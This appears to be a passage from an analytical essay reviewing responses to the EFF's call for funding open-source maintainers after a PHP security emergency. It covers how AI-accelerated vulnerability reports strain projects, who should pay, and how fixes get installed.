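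Goodtech's demand is easier to act on than the EFF's original. A large listed company would know the demand applied to it, and PHP and curl are short of paid working time. But readers who mistake this version for the EFF's will wrongly believe that the EFF has proposed paying maintainers' wages. Goodtech may have a reason to prefer the stronger wording, since its site promotes the products of Linagora, a French open-source software company.

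The anoni.net community published the most careful reply, *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery*, on November 7. It checks Quintin's figures and points out that the EFF asks companies for money and people without proposing an amount, a mechanism or a fund, but it does not argue against companies contributing.

It also notes that Quintin describes volunteers working in their free time, while the PHP Foundation describes a small group of paid developers with a little volunteer help. The difference affects what a donation could do. Hiring a volunteer may mean persuading them to leave another job. A part-time contractor already knows the code and has a contract, so the Foundation could quickly pay for more hours if the contractor is available.

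The third reply came from a reader of the Japanese translation, who posts on Mastodon as Spiegel. Spiegel writes that everyone already understands the problem and the question is what to do about it. According to Spiegel, projects regularly fail for lack of people, spare time or money, few volunteers enjoy working on the fine details of code, and AI does not handle those details unprompted. Spiegel blames a society that puts productivity first and uses up people's free time and peace of mind, and compares it to Michael Ende's novel *Momo*, in which men in gray steal people's time.

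On this view, paying for maintenance treats only a symptom, so Spiegel calls it a partial fix. A salary answers part of the objection, because a paid maintainer no longer has to find spare time for the work. It helps less with recruitment, because many people first learn a program by tinkering with it unpaid, and a project that pays its current experts still needs newcomers with free time to do that.

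### Agreement that the work exceeds the staff

Bianca Kastl, a columnist for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, also looked for a social cause, about twelve hours before the EFF published. On October 21, someone had asked Kastl why the internet was broken. Kastl (2026), in *Wir stehen auf den Schultern vieler kleiner Giganten* ("We stand on the shoulders of many small giants"), answered that it was running again in many places but still broken, largely because of the digital world's lopsided social structure.

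Elizabeth Barron of the PHP Foundation gave Reuters an interview on the day of the EFF post. In the report, which The Express Tribune carried, Barron says AI has made programmers more efficient but has also added to maintainers' work, because reviewing contributions and bug reports takes "a massive amount of human input and experience". The Foundation had no evidence that hackers had successfully exploited the flaws before they became public, or on sites that had installed the fix. Barron therefore argued for more money because companies and governments depend so much on PHP, and did not claim that attackers had done great damage.

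A week later, Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, made the broader claim to Al Jazeera that fixing all the known vulnerabilities was "simply not possible with the resources in place". The report, republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *Why AI could threaten much of the world’s digital infrastructure* (2026), also cites Google, which said it had found more than 1,000 security bugs for its latest Chrome browser update. That was more than in the previous two dozen updates combined.

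Google has paid engineers to deal with that number. Brock is concerned about the smaller foundations, which face the same kind of increase but lack "hundreds of millions in funding." But fixing every known flaw is a very demanding standard. Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws, so a project can leave many bugs open for a while and still protect its users if it can tell which ones are dangerous. That judgment can go badly wrong, as it did with the PHP memory flaw.

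In November, Robin Bender Ginn, executive director of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects such as Node.js, described the strain to Politico Europe. "We're running on fumes," Ginn said, adding that the situation "keeps me up at night". Politico interviewed more than a dozen security leaders and people who help keep the internet running for the article, which Slashdot quotes at length. By then, similar warnings had spread to the Java programming language and the web server NGINX.

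Helmut Reisinger, who heads Palo Alto Networks' European business, told Politico that the company was seeing roughly ten times as many incidents as about four months earlier. He expects the steady run of attacks and scares to become normal. The company sells protection against such attacks, and an "incident" can be anything from a blocked attempt to a serious break-in, so the figure is a poor measure of damage.

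All of these people agree with Quintin that too few people maintain important code. Al Jazeera says more explicitly than Quintin that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic depend on open-source software while their own AI tools are now finding flaws in it faster than small foundations can respond.

### How many reports are false

Quintin writes that some of the reports reaching maintainers are false and many are real. Politico gives more weight to the false ones. Ginn called AI-generated reports "quite verbose", and Juhan Lepassaar, who heads the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, said it had also seen a pattern of false positives.

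Daniel Stenberg's experience at curl seems to contradict this, because the project has had almost no invented reports since spring. Part of the disagreement may be about what "false" means. Only four of Anthropic's 45 November findings in curl described no real fault, but 40 were not vulnerabilities, and some people would count all 40 as false positives. Politico's claim that maintainers are "inundated" links to curl's public list of issues that mention Anthropic, which fits this explanation.

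Projects also differ in the reports they receive. A famous program written in C may get careful reports from leading laboratories, while a less closely watched one gets whatever people with cheaper tools send in. Lepassaar gave no figures, so we can't tell from the remark how common false reports are across Europe.

The best remedy depends on how accurate the reports are. If most were false, the cheapest solution would be to make senders check them first, and AI companies could do much of that without giving maintainers any money. But accurate reports about ordinary bugs still need someone who knows the code, so the EFF's request for people makes more sense as reports become more accurate.

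### Whether companies or governments should pay

Les-Tilleuls.coop, the French cooperative that sponsors PHP, is closest to the EFF's view on who should pay. Hamerel writes that large companies do too little, and that the web would not depend on a handful of people if each company contributed in proportion to what it takes from open source. Like Quintin, Hamerel attributes the stalled PHP fix to a lack of time and does not mention the security team's trouble making decisions.

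Hamerel goes further than Quintin on what companies can do. They can sponsor the PHP Foundation, contribute to the projects they use, or set aside working time for their own staff, who would learn how the language works internally. Hamerel argues that if a cooperative of 80 people can afford this, much larger companies can too. They surely can, but the cooperative has a stronger motive than most because its business is built on PHP. A bank with a few PHP sites among thousands of other systems has more money but less reason to spend it on PHP.

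In Germany, the consultant Christian Knebel directed the accusation at the state, comparing public bodies that use open-source software to passengers riding without a ticket (*Der Staat fährt schwarz. Oktober 2026 im E-Government-Rückblick*, 2026). Federal, state and local authorities had taken sites offline on October 21, including the state of Hesse's main website and the pages for contacting the police online. One federal body, the Sovereign Tech Agency, had paid for PHP's 2024 audit, but many others used the language for free.

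Knebel proposes that public authorities buy maintenance through their ordinary contracts. An authority that orders a website could require the supplier to pay for the upkeep of the code the site depends on. Knebel also wants authorities to have a list of the components in their software, because an office that doesn't know what it runs can only shut its systems down when a security warning comes. Knebel advises public authorities for a living and could gain work from these changes.

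The sums in German contracts show what this could mean. Sebastian Bergmann, writing for the PHP Foundation in September, reports that Germany is spending €108 million over four years to move federal websites to a new version of its standard publishing system, which runs on PHP. The budget breaks down as follows:

- €73.2 million for moving and relaunching the sites
- €26.88 million for product development and support
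- €8 million for operations

Bergmann compares this with the $730,534 that the Foundation received in donations in 2025, but declines to conclude that PHP deserves better treatment. That is fair, since moving hundreds of websites is a different job from maintaining a language. Still, reserving 1% of the contracts for upkeep would provide €270,000 a year. Even at one dollar to the euro, that is more than a third of what the Foundation spent in 2025. The authorities would have to divide the money between PHP and the publishing software built on it, which also needs maintainers.

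A contract also avoids one weakness of the EFF's appeal, which depends on persuading companies to give away money they could keep. The authority has already decided to spend its money, and the supplier has to include the maintenance payment in its price. But public buyers often choose the cheapest offer, so the requirement would have to apply to every bidder.

### Getting the fixes installed

The clearest disagreement about the remedy appeared on November 3 in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), an OpenSSF guest post by Jeff Borek and Mike Linksvayer. They agree that open-source security needs steady funding, but say that a flaw remains dangerous wherever someone still runs the old software. They therefore argue that funding for PHP's developers and pressure on everyone else to install the fixes should grow together.

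Borek and Linksvayer divide the work among several groups. Maintainers write and release a fix. Distributors and companies that sell products containing the code have to pass the fix on, explain clearly what customers should do, and make safe settings and updates the easy choice. Operators have to find out whether they are affected and install the fix. Borek and Linksvayer think customers should not need expert knowledge to make up for avoidable weaknesses in a product they bought.

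OpenSSF had held this position for years. When the White House's cybersecurity office asked for advice on open-source software in 2023, the group made faster adoption of fixed components its first priority. The news site Tom's Hardware blamed both problems in one headline, which begins *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* and goes on to cite services that run old, unsupported versions.

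Quintin says little about this second half of the problem. A company could give the PHP Foundation $100,000 and leave its own servers unpatched. Funding can make fixes easier to install, as it did when PHP's developers prepared them for versions they no longer supported, but it can't help a site that nobody maintains.

Borek and Linksvayer also want funders to pay for expertise, testing, decision-making and maintenance as well as audits, because PHP's developers found it harder to choose a safe repair than to spot the problem. They cite the Sovereign Tech Agency's view that steady investment can also pay for improvements that prevent later flaws. Their advice is more useful to a donor than Quintin's general request because they identify where PHP's developers got stuck. OpenSSF manages security grants itself, so it would probably handle some of the money it recommends spending.

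After PHP's second round of critical flaws in November, the magazine PHP Architect published the kind of guidance Borek and Linksvayer have in mind. *PHP's November security release* explains what each of the seven flaws does, what fixed it and how readers can confirm that their servers have the update.

### New commitments by early December

Several commitments that might look like responses to the October emergency began before it. On September 2, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) described an industry race to protect open-source software.

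| Commitment | Made public | Connection to October | Money or promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers from Akrites members | June 25 | Earlier | Promise of staff |
| Daniel Scherzer's temporary security job at PHP | September 9 | Earlier | Work paid for by an existing grant |
| bunny.net's sponsorship of the PHP Foundation | September 29 | Earlier, from June | Yearly membership |
| Sovereign Tech Agency's investment in OpenJS | October 22 | One day after the PHP release, for other software | Funding for planned research |

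News coverage does not appear to have named a new PHP sponsor between October 21 and early December. This is weak evidence that none joined, because announcements can come late. *Meet bunny.net* (Barron, 2026) introduced the company, which delivers and protects web traffic, about three months after it became a sponsor. With a similar delay, a company that signed up in the week of the emergency might not be announced until 2027.

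The Foundation's public ledger on Open Collective is better evidence because it records money received. By April 2026 it showed 2,161 contributions, slightly more than half of them one-time payments. Entries after October would show whether the publicity brought in more money, and another year of payments would show whether any increase lasted.

The new sponsor, bunny.net, joined at the Silver level, which costs $12,000 a year, or about $10,600 after fees at the 2025 rate. The Foundation would need 14 more sponsors at that level to cover a deficit the size of its 2025 deficit, before it could pay anyone for extra hours.

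Supporters were still asking for money five weeks after the release. On November 25, the Community Corner podcast published PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*. Marks and the host, Scott Keck-Warren, discuss how existing funding had prepared PHP for the emergency, and end by advising listeners to give what they can and convince their bosses to contribute. The EFF post lacks this advice about bosses. Quintin addresses corporations, but in many companies the only people who know that the business depends on PHP are programmers with no budget.

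The conversation also covers AI hiding which programming language a person is using. If people who build a website with an AI assistant never learn that it runs on PHP, they are unlikely to think of paying for PHP's upkeep. Nils Adermann's worry that people won't care enough to act would then apply even to some of PHP's newest users.

Governments also responded by preparing for future emergencies. Japan planned to simulate cyberattacks, according to a headline in The Express Tribune. An agency can use an exercise to check whether it knows which servers to update, but the exercise doesn't pay anyone to write the update. The calls for public money came from outside government. Borek and Linksvayer want governments to act as funders, users, participants and lawmakers, and Knebel wants them to change their contracts. These recommendations don't commit any government to spending money.

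The investment in Ginn's foundation is public money, but it funds work on a different language and tests a different idea. According to the OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS* (2026), researchers will use Node.js to sort vulnerabilities by risk, then test whether developers can fix some of them through the normal public process instead of in secret. The announcement came so soon after the PHP release that the two sides had almost certainly agreed on the project earlier.

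curl began a similar policy four days after that announcement, so the research could show other projects whether to follow. If it works, maintainers could share more of the load with outsiders, and PHP might benefit without receiving any of the money. The difficult cases will be flaws whose danger nobody yet understands. PHP's memory flaw was such a case in 2024, and a system that sorted flaws by known risk might have sent it to the public list. More people could then have helped to choose a fix, and attackers could have started looking for an exploit two years earlier.
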